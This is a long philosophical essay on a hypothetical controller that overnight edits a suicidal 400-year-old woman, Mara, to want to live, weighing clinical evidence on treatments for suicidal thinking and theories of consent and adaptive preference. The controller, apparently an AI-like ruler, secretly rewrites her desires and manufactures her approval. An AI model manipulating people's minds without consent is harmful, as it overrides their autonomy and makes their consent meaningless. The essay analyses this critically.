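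Relief from a dose is often short. *Ketamine and Esketamine in Neurology and Psychiatry* reports that the effect on suicidal thoughts usually lasts hours to days, and describes this period as a window in which to start longer treatments. *Effects of ketamine on individual symptoms and symptom networks of depression*, which also compared ketamine with salt water, looked only at patients who had no active suicidal thoughts the day after the infusion. Ketamine patients had lower odds of such thoughts at three weeks, but by day 30 the difference was no longer significant.

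Repeated doses may prolong the effect. In *Effectiveness of Intranasal Esketamine on Suicidal Ideation and Depressive Symptoms*, 80 patients took esketamine, a close relative of ketamine, as a nasal spray. Their average score for suicidal thoughts on another common scale, the Columbia, fell from 1.56 to 0.78 in a week and to 0.12 after six months. There was no comparison group, and the French placebo patients showed how much people can improve without the drug. *Intranasal Esketamine Versus Other Pharmacological Strategies in Treatment-Resistant Depression* compared 30 patients on esketamine with 32 on other drugs, but the patients were not randomly assigned. Suicidal thoughts fell faster and further on esketamine, but the two groups improved about equally in managing daily life.

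Relief can also create a new desire. *Ketamine addiction following a single sub-anaesthetic ketamine treatment for acute suicidality* (Roelandt, Strous and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-year-old woman whose suicidal thoughts eased briefly after one dose of ketamine in a pilot study. She sought out illegal ketamine to get the calm back, was using it daily within weeks, and attempted suicide when she lost access to it. One case can't show how often this happens, but real treatments can have this side effect, unlike the controller's edit.

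Doctors have long hoped that lithium, which works slowly, protects people with mood disorders from suicide. Katz and colleagues added either lithium or a placebo to the usual care of 519 American veterans who had survived a recent suicidal crisis. They had planned to enroll more than 1,800, but stopped early because the trial had almost no prospect of showing a benefit. Within a year, 25.5% of the lithium group and 23.5% of the placebo group had attempted suicide, begun an attempt that was interrupted, entered hospital to prevent one, or died by suicide. The groups' scores for suicidal thoughts did not differ either.

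Only 17% of the veterans took at least four-fifths of their pills, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of prescribing lithium than about the effect of taking it. Even among those who took their pills, the result did not favour lithium. *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment* pools 13 earlier trials with 3,836 patients and finds that the odds of a suicidal act were about half as high on lithium. But those trials recorded only 50 suicidal acts, and only as adverse events. Katz and colleagues set out to measure suicidal behaviour and recorded 127 patients with an event, so their trial is the more convincing test of adding lithium to ordinary care.

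Clozapine, an antipsychotic, has the best long-term result of any drug. Meltzer, Alphs and colleagues (2003), in *Clozapine treatment for suicidality in schizophrenia*, randomly assigned 980 patients at high risk of suicide to clozapine or olanzapine, another antipsychotic, and followed them for two years. Both groups saw staff equally often, because clozapine normally requires close monitoring and the extra attention alone might have helped. Thirty-four patients on clozapine attempted suicide, compared with 55 on olanzapine. Five patients on clozapine and three on olanzapine died by suicide, too few to compare.

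Clozapine may reduce suicide attempts simply because it controls psychosis better, without any special effect on the wish to die. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* raises this possibility, and the trial report did not settle it. Jan Volavka, in the commentary *Clozapine may be more effective than olanzapine for reducing suicidal behaviour*, leans toward a separate effect because the doses were lower than psychosis usually requires. He adds that about half the patients in each group also needed antidepressants.

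### Stimulating the brain

Magnetic stimulation sends pulses through the skull to parts of the brain involved in mood. The newest versions deliver in days a course that used to take weeks. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated intermittent theta burst stimulation effectively and rapidly reduces suicidal ideation*, gave 100 hospital patients with hard-to-treat depression two weeks of real or sham treatment. Suicidal thoughts improved enough to count as a response in 50% of patients who received the real treatment and 18% of those who received the sham, and the advantage lasted until the sixth week. Depression had begun to lift in the first week, before the groups differed clearly in suicidal thoughts, which is consistent with the idea that the wish to die fades because the depression lifts.

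Huang and colleagues used a faster schedule, giving 59 depressed adolescents twenty sessions in four days. Half received stimulation at one site and half at two. Average scores on the 38-point scale fell from 22.6 to 8.2 with two sites and from 23.3 to 13.9 with one. A month later both groups were still better than at the start, but the difference between them was no longer significant. Since everyone received real stimulation, we can't tell from this trial how much of either fall the stimulation caused.

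That weakness is common. HCPLive (2026) reports a 70% relative fall in the share of patients with suicidal thoughts after a manufacturer's deep stimulation treatment, but the trial compared a fast schedule with a standard one. *Non-invasive brain stimulation for suicidal ideation* describes a trial in which scores fell rapidly with both real and sham stimulation. Real stimulation had a slight early lead, which was gone by the second day.

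Electroconvulsive therapy is an older and cruder treatment in which doctors pass a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure, usually two or three times a week. In *Electroconvulsive therapy reduces suicidality and all-cause mortality in refractory depression*, Odermatt, Sarlon and colleagues (2025) combined 11 studies covering more than 43,000 people and found 34% lower odds of suicide among those who had the treatment, and a moderate fall in suicidal thoughts. Most of this evidence is observational, so patients who had the treatment may already have differed from those who didn't. The researchers found no significant effect of magnetic stimulation on suicidal thoughts, but their search ended in January 2024, before the newest trials.

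### Restoring a sense of meaning

Some people near the end of life want to die sooner because the time they have left seems pointless. In meaning-centred therapy, patients spend eight group sessions discussing where their lives have had meaning and where they might still find some. *Meaning-Centered Group Psychotherapy* (Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2015) compared it with ordinary supportive group therapy in 253 people with advanced cancer. The desire for a hastened death fell more in the meaning-centred groups, as did hopelessness and depression. Like cognitive therapy, it prompts people to reflect and lets them draw their own conclusions.

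Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, also seems able to reduce suicidal thoughts quickly. *Acute and Sustained Reductions in Loss of Meaning and Suicidal Ideation* (Ross et al., 2021) reanalyzed an earlier trial of a single dose combined with psychotherapy for people with life-threatening cancer. Among the eleven patients who had elevated suicidal thoughts at the start, scores dropped within eight hours and were still lower six and a half months later. The sample is tiny, and every patient eventually received the drug, so the long-term result has no comparison group.

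This may be the present treatment nearest to what the controller did to Mara. By the same evening, a chemical can change a person's view of whether their life is worth continuing, without any argument. But the patients knew what they were taking, had hours of therapy around it, and went through an experience they could afterwards describe and question, whereas Mara slept through the change.

### How far this is from an edit

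Nearly everyone in these trials was ill or in crisis, and nearly everyone had agreed to take part. The French patients had entered hospital voluntarily. Katz and colleagues enrolled only veterans who could appreciate the risks, and Huang and colleagues obtained written consent from the adolescents and their guardians. Doctors also treat some suicidal people against their will, usually because those people are judged unable to decide for themselves, but these trials are a poor guide to such cases.

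Mara would not have qualified for most of the studies, because she has no diagnosis. Strous, Roelandt and colleagues (2025) designed the nearest exception, *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)*, for 100 acutely suicidal patients regardless of diagnosis. They note that suicidality also occurs in people without any psychiatric disorder, and that little is known about how ketamine affects it as a distinct phenomenon. But the main measurement comes three hours after the dose, in people having an emergency, so someone who had calmly wanted to die for twenty years would be an unusual participant.

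The treatments also affect more than the wish to die. In Huang and colleagues' trial, the fall in suicidal thoughts was closely correlated with the fall in depression (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Ketamine may be more selective. *Ketamine in clinical practice* cites studies in which the drug's effect on suicidal thoughts appeared to be independent of its effect on depression. But a drug with such an independent effect can still change other things, and in the French trial hopelessness also fell.

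No known method removes a settled, reflective wish to die and leaves the rest of the person's mind intact. The trials hardly ever tested people with such a wish, so they give no reason to think that a stronger dose or a longer course of any treatment would remove it. Current scales would be little help in judging a method that did. Mara's morning would count as a full remission on Beck's scale, which has no item for whether she had agreed to the treatment.

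## What consent is worth after the change

Mara gave no permission before the edit, so any defense of the controller that appeals to her consent has to rely on what she says in the morning, which is that she is glad. We might take her gladness as evidence that the edit was good for her. Or we might take it as permission given afterwards, which would clear the controller of blame whether or not the edit was good for her. Her gladness could support one of these claims without supporting the other.

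### The parent's wager

People often do things to others and count on their agreement later. Parents make children go to the dentist and finish school, and most of the children eventually agree with them. Gerald Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, describes this as a wager by the parent that the child will one day see the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls this later agreement "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome, whatever the child thinks now. In Dworkin's view, parents may restrict children because children reason poorly about their own futures, but only in ways they can expect the children to accept eventually.

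The controller seems to have taken the same gamble, with a better chance of success. It overrode Mara for a single night, and she will have centuries to be grateful, whereas she would have had just as long to resent being kept alive by force. Her thanks can easily make the imposition feel like a favour.

But grown children do tell their parents that the boarding school was cruel or the piano lessons were a waste, because their upbringing left them with enough judgment to condemn parts of it. Mara can't reject her controller's edit in this way, because the edit also determines what she will think of it.

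Dworkin is warier about adults. He sees no gain in pretending that an interference isn't really one because the person would choose it if rational. He asks what protection rational people would agree to in advance, knowing that they have lapses, much as they might buy insurance. In the case of suicide, he thinks they would have no reason to accept an absolute prohibition but might well accept an enforced waiting period, because fear and depression can pass and the decision is irreversible. He even imagines a board that would have to meet the person, though the person wouldn't need its approval. Mara has waited twenty years, which ought to be long enough for any board. The controller took one night, and the edit is itself a far-reaching change that nobody is likely to reverse, so Dworkin's argument for delay applies to the controller too.

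### Approval that the intervention produces

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, also asks what people would agree to in advance if they chose principles for their society without knowing who they would be in it. He argues that they would authorise others to act for them when their reason fails, as long as we could argue that they would accept the decision on recovering. But he denies that later acceptance is enough. He imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view against their wishes. Rawls says that we may not do this to them, even if both would in time conscientiously accept their new beliefs.

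Rawls therefore adds two conditions. It must be evident that the person's reason and will have failed or are absent, and the intervention must follow the person's more permanent aims or, if these are unknown, secure the goods that people want whatever else they want. Otherwise, a rule meant to protect people from their own irrationality would "license assaults on one's convictions and character by any means" that promised to win consent later. According to the entry on paternalism in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (ed. Mandle and Reidy, 2015), Rawls would not let anyone stop a mature, mentally sound person from acting on settled convictions.

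In the base case, the controller can't point to any failure of Mara's reason. Her permanent aims are less clear. She has wanted to die for twenty years, but she is 400, and for most of the other 380 she presumably wanted to live. The controller's best argument under Rawls's account is probably that it restored the aims she had held for longest. That argument is strained, since people are entitled to change their minds and twenty years is long enough to settle a conviction.

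Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, gives later agreement a much larger role, because she makes actual consent the foundation of justified paternalism. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, explains that Carter's definition covers people who consent explicitly before or after the interference, or who are disposed to consent when asked or given relevant information. Mara seems to meet this definition easily, but Carter excludes consent that the interference itself produces by distorting the person's beliefs or desires, as brainwashing does.

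An example from Mill shows the reason for excluding consent that the intervention itself produced. Someone pulls a stranger back from an unsafe bridge, with no time to explain. The stranger is thankful when he learns that the bridge was rotten, but he would have been annoyed if it had been sound, so the pull itself didn't produce his gratitude.

A designer who builds a mind from nothing can also build in its approval. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that AIs able to evaluate their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they also think we should try not to create minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They argue that informed consent doesn't reliably protect an AI's interests when someone has engineered the consent, even if the AI is as capable as a human adult. So they require approval, as Rawls does, but don't treat it as sufficient.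 Their worry about misery wouldn't count against Mara's controller, because she isn't miserable. But Mara had held her convictions for twenty years, whereas a newly built mind has none for its designer to override.

### How much her agreement tells us

A defender of the edit might say that Mara is like the stranger on the bridge because she too has learned something, in her case that her life is worth living. We can test this by asking how likely she would be to say her life is worth living if it weren't.

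Let H be the claim that the edit was good for her, by whatever standard one prefers, and let A be the fact that she sincerely approves of it afterwards. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that she approves if the edit was good for her, divided by the probability that she approves if it was not. A ratio of 10 would make her approval strong evidence that the edit was good for her. If the edit makes her approve in either case, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio would also be 1 for an unreliable edit that left 60% of people glad whether or not it was good for them.

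Suppose that a controller edits 1,000 people like Mara, and that this is good for 300 of them. If the edit is perfect, all 1,000 are glad in the morning, so a glad person still has a 30% chance of having benefited. An ordinary treatment that also helps 300 of 1,000 people, but leaves their judgment alone, might please 90% of those it helps and 20% of those it doesn't. Then 270 of the people it helped are glad, along with 140 of the others, so a glad person has a 66% chance of having benefited.

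Most conceivable edits would fall somewhere between these. The table gives invented figures for four interventions, each with the same starting chance of 30%.

| Intervention | Glad if it was good for them | Glad if it was not | Likelihood ratio of gladness | Chance it was good, if glad | Chance it was good, if not glad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 66% | 5% |
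| Edit that only revives interest in things | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 45% | 4% |
| Edit that also changes judgment, with some failures | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 32% | 8% |
| Perfect edit | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | nobody complains |

If an edit changes people's judgment but sometimes fails, their reactions still give some evidence of whether they benefited, though nearly all of it comes from the complaints. Gladness raises the chance that a person benefited only from 30% to 32%, whereas a complaint lowers it to 8%. Of the 76 people who complain, 70 have good reason to. A controller that cared how these people were doing would study those 76 closely, while one that wanted approval would edit them again. If the second edit worked at the same rates, only about seven people would still be complaining, and the chance that a glad person had benefited would fall back to 30.2%.

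None of this shows that the edit was bad for Mara. The controller might have excellent grounds for thinking it would be good for her, and so start from 95% instead of 30%. But then those grounds have to justify the edit. Her approval in the morning is excellent evidence that the edit worked, but it adds nothing to the case for making it. Someone who thinks a life goes well just by feeling glad to the person living it will reject this setup, since on that view making Mara glad is enough to make the edit good for her.

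### The rival editor

Suppose a second controller with the same tools had reached Mara first and, thinking that twenty years of reflection deserved support, removed her last hesitations about dying. She wakes certain that her life is complete and thanks it for the clarity. Whichever controller edited her, she would be appalled by the other's plan. If sincere agreement afterwards were enough to justify an edit, it would justify whichever edit came first. Rawls's example of the two converts illustrates the same point, since the process carries them in opposite directions and both end up content.

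The problem can arise without a controller, or even a second person. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Harman asks when the prediction that you will be glad you did something is a good reason to do it. Often it seems to be. Harman wonders whether to work on a paper or see a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. But a parent may have to decide whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If the parent decides against it, the child's deafness will shape his character and friendships, and the parent will love him as he is and be glad of the choice. If the parent decides in favour, the child will grow up differently, and the parent will love him as he is then and be glad of that choice. The reasoning therefore supports both choices, so it must be going wrong somewhere.

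Harman sets aside the cases where reasoning from later gladness obviously goes wrong, such as a drug that leads you into terrible choices while making you glad you took it. Mara's gladness about her edit, unlike the drug taker's, may be reasonable. Within a year she might have close friends she would otherwise never have met, and she would not be deluded to be glad of them. Harman's puzzle concerns this kind of gladness, which is reasonable and rests on no misleading evidence but may still be a poor guide to what one should have done.

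Harman traces the reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge values, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because a future self who knows at least as much as you do is a kind of expert. Harman rejects the version for desires because people can reasonably prefer the traits that have made them who they are, even if they would be better off without them. An attachment can make it reasonable to be glad of the past, even if it wasn't a reason at the time to bring that past about.

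This argument goes further against Mara's approval than the likelihood ratio does. Even if the controller had left her opinion of the edit alone, and she came to be glad of it through ten years of ordinary friendships, her gladness wouldn't show that editing her had been right. The principle wouldn't help the controller even if it were true, because it applies only when the later self is in no worse a position to judge, and the two sides disagree about whether the edit improved or damaged Mara's ability to judge her own life.

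Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) applies the same scrutiny to decisions we make for other people, using an example from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but that wouldn't have justified breaking his legs. Howard argues that the father considers his son's attitudes in only one possible future. If he had left the boy's legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too.

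Howard thinks future attitudes can help justify a decision if we compare them across all the relevant futures. The comparison doesn't settle much in Mara's case. It counts against keeping her alive by force, since she would resent it. But it rates the controller's edit and the rival's equally, and if she dies, she will have no later attitude to compare.

### Glad and still wronged

Even if a person's later approval showed that an edit had been good for them, it wouldn't follow that they had permitted it. In an example from Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. Chwang describes consent as an attitude of not minding, in which you give up any claim to compensation. It has little to do with gratitude, and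 you can consent to something without wanting it at all.

Dax Cowart made the same distinction about his own life. In 1973, when he was 25, a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned Cowart so badly that he lost his sight and most of the use of his hands. He repeatedly asked for his agonising burn treatment to stop so that he could die. A psychiatrist judged him competent to decide, but his doctors kept treating him. He later became a lawyer, married, and said that he was happy to be alive. Yet he insisted for the rest of his life that the doctors had wronged him, and said that if it happened again he would want the choice to be his, even knowing how well things could turn out.

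Cowart could say both things because his doctors had treated his burns without altering his judgment. His happiness is therefore evidence that survival was good for him, and his complaint is evidence about whether they had the right to force it on him. Mara might also be able to say that she is glad to be alive and that the controller had no right to change her, which would suggest that the edit was fairly narrow. If the controller had anticipated that complaint and removed it too, she would be more content, but her testimony would be weaker evidence. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* distinguishes two concerns about autonomy, nonalienation and sovereignty. The edited Mara may have nonalienation, in that her new desires feel like her own, but have lost sovereignty, her authority to decide.

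Treating later approval as permission raises another problem. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) uses an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, in which someone steals your property and you later approve. It was still a theft, and your approval can't turn it into a loan. A right to refuse would protect us very little if other people could act first and wait to see whether we waived it, and even less if they could make sure that we waived it.

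Chwang thinks that this is too hasty, and that if consent beforehand can make an act permissible, consent afterwards sometimes can too. Chwang argues that each objection to later consent applies equally to earlier consent. One objection is that later consent might never come, since lightning might strike the person first, but relying on earlier consent is also risky, since a surgeon can be misled about what a patient said yesterday. Chwang also argues that brainwashing invalidates consent because it bypasses the person's reason, whether it happens before or after the act. If someone changes her mind because of brainwashing, Chwang adds, her earlier opinion surely counts for more. So Chwang, who defends later consent in some cases, wouldn't accept Mara's.

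Psychiatric hospitals offer the nearest thing to a large-scale test, since researchers have interviewed many people who were admitted against their will. Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed American patients on admission and again some weeks after discharge. Of those who had first said that they didn't need to be in hospital, 52% later thought that they had. But their sense of having been coerced hadn't faded, and those who had felt coerced were not grateful, even when they had changed their minds about the need, so many of them gave something like Cowart's answer.

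*Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2009) found that 40% of the patients reached in England after a year thought their admission had been justified. The researchers reached only about a quarter of the 1,570 people admitted, and the rest may well have felt differently. A later study led by Priebe in eleven European countries found that approval after three months was higher but varied widely by country, from 46% to 86%.

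These figures are useful mainly because they are so far from 100%. Hospital treatment also changes minds, sometimes with drugs, so a patient's later approval isn't wholly independent of it. But more than half of an English sample remained unconvinced after treatment, so treatment clearly doesn't guarantee approval, and the approval of the rest deserves some weight. Later disapproval doesn't prove that an admission was wrong. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, which discusses interfering with people whose decision-making is substantially impaired, argues that someone's later condemnation makes further interference wrong but leaves the original act justified, provided nobody knew at the time that the person would object. The person can therefore stop further interference by objecting, but someone whose desires had been perfectly edited would never object.

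### Asking every morning

Suppose the controller makes a hundredth of the change each night for a hundred nights, and asks Mara each morning whether to continue. She might accept a slight lift in her mood on the first night although she would have refused the whole change, and each small step makes her a little readier to accept the next. She could go from firmly refusing the change to enthusiastically welcoming it without ever agreeing to anything large, even though this process looks far more respectful than an overnight change.

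Her yes also becomes less informative. Suppose that on the first morning she has a 90% chance of saying yes if the whole change would be good for her and a 20% chance if it wouldn't, as with the ordinary treatment in the table. Suppose both chances then rise steadily to 100% by the last morning. The likelihood ratio of a yes falls from 4.5 at the start to about 1.6 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. A no stays equally informative on every morning before the last, because she remains eight times as likely to say no if the change would be bad for her as if it would be good.

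A controller that took her answers seriously would therefore describe the whole course to her before the first night and stop permanently if she ever refused. It wouldn't treat her later consent as confirming her initial consent. Ordinary therapy has a milder form of this problem, because patients who improve also come to think better of the treatment. But they can miss a week and talk to someone else about the treatment, and the therapist has no direct access to the part of them that decides whether to come back.

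### When an earlier wish meets a later contentment

Dementia produces a conflict like Mara's without any controller. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman he called Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and was one of the happiest people he had ever known. She painted the same picture day after day and enjoyed her peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who made the argument about parents) imagines that Margo had signed a document years earlier, while competent, requesting that if she developed Alzheimer's she receive no treatment for any other life-threatening illness, or even that someone end her life.

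Ronald Dworkin argues that the document should carry authority. He distinguishes people's experiential interests, in enjoying what they do, from their critical interests, in living a life they think worthwhile. Margo still enjoys plenty of things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the last view she formed before losing that ability still stands. He accepts that respecting her autonomy may mean letting a happy woman die.

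In her reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape. People who sign advance directives may know little about living with dementia, and they lose the chance to revise their instructions just when experience might have changed their minds. Dresser thinks the woman enjoying her sandwiches has interests now, and that her carers should protect them.

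In April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled on the case of a doctor who had carried out euthanasia on a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's, relying on a written request she had made earlier. The court held that a doctor may act on such a request when the patient can no longer express her wishes, as long as the other legal conditions are met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of relief. The doctor must also watch for behaviour or remarks suggesting that the patient's condition isn't the one she had in mind when she wrote the request. This ruling gives the earlier self much less authority than Ronald Dworkin would. The woman in the Dutch case was in great distress but Margo was not, so on the face of it no Dutch doctor could act on Margo's document.

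Suppose Mara had also left a document asking to be allowed to die even if someone made her want to live. Dresser would presumably side with the woman who now enjoys her life. Ronald Dworkin's argument wouldn't clearly support the document either, because it depends on Margo having lost the ability to judge her life as a whole, an ability the edited Mara may still have. So both views probably protect her from her earlier wishes (leaving aside whether she is still the same person). But a duty not to kill the edited Mara doesn't justify the edit. We would owe Rawls's converts the same protection, even though we would have been wrong to convert them.

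### The edit Mara asks for

Suppose that Mara herself asks the controller to take the wish away. She makes this request before the controller has altered her mind, so it carries information that her thanks in the morning didn't. She is much more likely to ask if she experiences the wish as an affliction than if she regards it as her considered judgment.

Consent given in advance also works as permission. It lets a person control what others may do to her, which in Gunderson's account is a large part of the point of having a right to refuse. Gerald Dworkin sees no theoretical problem in using force to help a smoker who wants to quit but lacks the willpower, since nobody is imposing on him a good he rejects. If Mara hates her wish to die and has spent years trying to be rid of it, the controller is helping her do what she was already trying to do.

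Gerald Dworkin's best-known example of prior consent is Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders while the Sirens are singing. They are entitled to refuse when he begs them to untie him. Once the ship is out of earshot, Odysseus has his old judgment back and can tell the sailors whether they did right. Mara doesn't get her old judgment back after the edit, so nothing she says later can correct a mistake, and her request alone has to justify the edit. The controller should therefore take care to tell her what else will change and give her time to think, much as Dworkin would have society do before a suicide.

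The controller should also keep to what she asked for. If she wanted only relief from boredom, it would exceed her permission by also overturning her idea of a finished life. If she changed her mind the evening before, it should stop, unless she had foreseen this and, like Odysseus, given it good reason to disregard her second thoughts. It would be inconsistent to accept her consent as the decision of a competent person if it would have treated her refusal as a symptom.

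Getting consent beforehand isn't a complete safeguard, because a controller can manipulate someone into requesting the change as well as into being grateful for it. As Chwang points out, consent that someone has brainwashed you into giving is worthless even if you give it in advance. If the controller has spent ten years steering Mara towards asking for the change, we learn little more from her request than we did from her gladness.

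The rule that nobody may die also casts doubt on Mara's consent. If the controller has told her that it will never let her die, she may ask for the edit only because the alternative is centuries of wanting what she can't have. People can validly consent to second-best options. Chwang's example is agreeing to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant because insisting on your own risks eating alone. But here the controller has itself ruled out what Mara most wanted, then offered to stop her wanting it. Her request would mean much more if death had been open to her. Some of the Belgian patients found that they could go on living once doctors had given them permission to die. If Mara had the same permission and still asked for the edit, it would be hard to say how the controller had wronged her by agreeing.

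## What theories of adaptive preference say about the edited person

Mara's thanks in the morning can't justify the edit. But she now wants to live, and other people have to decide how much that wish should count, for instance when she consents to something because of it. Philosophers have asked the same question about desires that people form by adjusting to narrow or unjust lives, and have proposed several tests of whether such a desire is the person's own.

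The tests give different results for different versions of the edit. In the secret version, Mara never learns what the controller did. In the disclosed version, the controller still edits her without asking, but tells her everything in the morning. In the requested version, she asks for the edit under no pressure and knows what it will do.

### Whether Mara has adapted

The modern discussion starts with Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983). LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, the fox stops wanting the grapes through an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster separates this from other ways in which preferences change. A woman who moves to a city and discovers that she likes it has learned something, and would still prefer the city if she could move back, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again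 if someone lowered the vine. Elster also separates it from character planning, in which someone sees her limits and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, and from manipulation, in which other people shape her preferences.

By these distinctions, the edit in the base case is strictly manipulation, because the controller changed Mara's desires and her own mind did not adapt. Suppose the controller had instead kept her alive by force. After thirty years of refusals, she might have come to think that death had never been such an attractive prospect, and that would have been sour grapes.

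Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that even ordinary adaptation is rarer than it looks. A teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she will never write great music, so she takes up philosophy. Her ranking is the same as before, so her preferences haven't adapted. They would have adapted only if she came to prefer philosophy even when a career as a great composer was open to her. Contentment doesn't prove adaptation either. Enoch mentions research showing that people with permanent colostomy bags are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than people whose bags are temporary, but would still rather not have one. Likewise, a captive Mara might have become quite cheerful and still have chosen death as soon as the controller allowed it.

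When people may have adapted their preferences, one can sometimes find out what they want by offering them the missing option. This won't work with the edited Mara, because the edit ensures that she will refuse it.

Not every objection to adaptive preferences applies to Mara. Enoch thinks they are usually irrational in one respect, because they respond to the wrong kind of reason. If someone pays you to believe that the number of stars is even, the money gives you a reason to believe it but isn't evidence that it's true. Similarly, the pain of wanting grapes you can't reach is a reason to stop wanting them, but it doesn't make them sour. The controller may have reasoned like this about Mara, whose wish was making her unhappy and was never going to come true, but Mara herself didn't. Her new wish is no more irrational than hunger, unless the edit also gave her beliefs she has no evidence for,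 such as that the next century will be delightful.

Two of Elster's other objections apply fully. He objected that adaptation happens without the person's awareness, and the controller edited Mara while she was asleep. He also doubted that such preferences should guide social choice. The controller can't defend its rule against dying by saying that Mara is happy to go on living, because the rule is the reason it made her happy to do so.

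### Influence that has to stay hidden

Most preferences form without our noticing, so this can't be wrong in general. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives the examples of wanting food and sleep, which people hardly ever cultivate on purpose. On Colburn's account, the problem is covert influence, which explains a person's commitment only as long as she doesn't know about it. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour if he thinks he believes it solely because he can't reach them. In an example that Colburn takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it because it is nice.

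Colburn objects to covert influence because he thinks autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Other people explaining why a harpist plays will normally include the reasons she gives. But if a cult has brainwashed a new member who says she joined because she saw the light, nobody else explaining why she joined will take that at face value.

After a secret edit, Mara will say that she wants to live because of her friends and her garden, while anyone who knows the facts will say it is because the controller changed her brain one night. The edit counts as covert influence only if it would stop explaining her desire once she knew about it. If the controller did its job well, she would want to live just as much after finding out, and the edit would still explain why, so it would not count. Colburn's cinema example suggests a different answer. Someone who learns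 about the single frames may go on wanting ice cream, but Colburn thinks the explanation then changes. Either he finds his own reasons for wanting it, or he disowns the desire and it becomes an unwelcome craving. If the same is true of Mara, the secret edit does count as covert influence. It is less clear what to say if she learns the truth, finds no reasons of her own, and contentedly goes on wanting to live.

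A disclosed edit may pass Colburn's test if Mara's friends and garden are enough to sustain her wish to live once she knows where it came from. But the controller would have to tell her everything it changed because, as Colburn notes, higher-order preferences can have covert explanations too. Suppose the controller tells Mara that it revived her interest in things, but not that it also lowered her standard for a life worth living. She will then judge the first change by a standard whose origin she doesn't know. Even an edit that passes could be objectionable for some other reason, since Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as necessary for deciding for oneself but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

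The requested edit passes more easily, and Colburn nearly describes it in a footnote. Someone who has tried and failed to reshape his own preferences might ask an expert in covert preference change to do it for him. This still counts as character planning, because his decision to use the expert's covert techniques is not itself covert. Mara could even ask the controller not to tell her how it will make the edit.

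### Endorsement at every level

Donald Bruckner proposed a more permissive test in 2009. According to Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. The test depends on whether she could autonomously keep the preference, however she acquired it. An example from Breakey makes this test attractive. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game, and she would feel a serious loss if somebody stopped her playing. It would be strange to disregard her love of tennis because of what her parents did.

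Mara passes this test in all three versions, but too easily, because the controller can edit her standards along with her wish. Amy's parents, by contrast, drilled her in tennis but left the rest of her mind to develop more or less normally, so she can ask whether the game is worth the hours, and some people with her history decide that it isn't.

Endorsement can fail as a safeguard even when nobody has edited the person's desires. Enoch's main example, which goes back to reports by Serene Khader, is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Suppose she identifies with this preference completely and has no desire at any level that conflicts with it. On Frankfurt's theory, this harmony would make her more autonomous. Enoch thinks it makes her less autonomous, because it shows how deeply oppression has shaped her desires.

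Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes how such harmony could come about. A gay man grows up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men aren't open to him. His community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone who has that preference, and then to prefer being someone who prefers that, and so on. (Alfred Mele's story of a scholar whom others remake overnight, and who then endorses her new values, causes the same difficulty.)

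The test could cause harm if a controller acted on it. If the edit left one trace of the old Mara, a faint wish that she wanted to live a little less, any theory that measures autonomy by harmony would count that wish as a defect. A controller trying to make her autonomous by that measure would edit her again to remove the wish, even though it was the only part of her attitude to living that was still her own.

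The edited person's endorsement of their new desires carries weight when it comes from judgment that the edit did not change. Bruckner was defending people who make the best of their lives, and usually nobody has tampered with their judgment.

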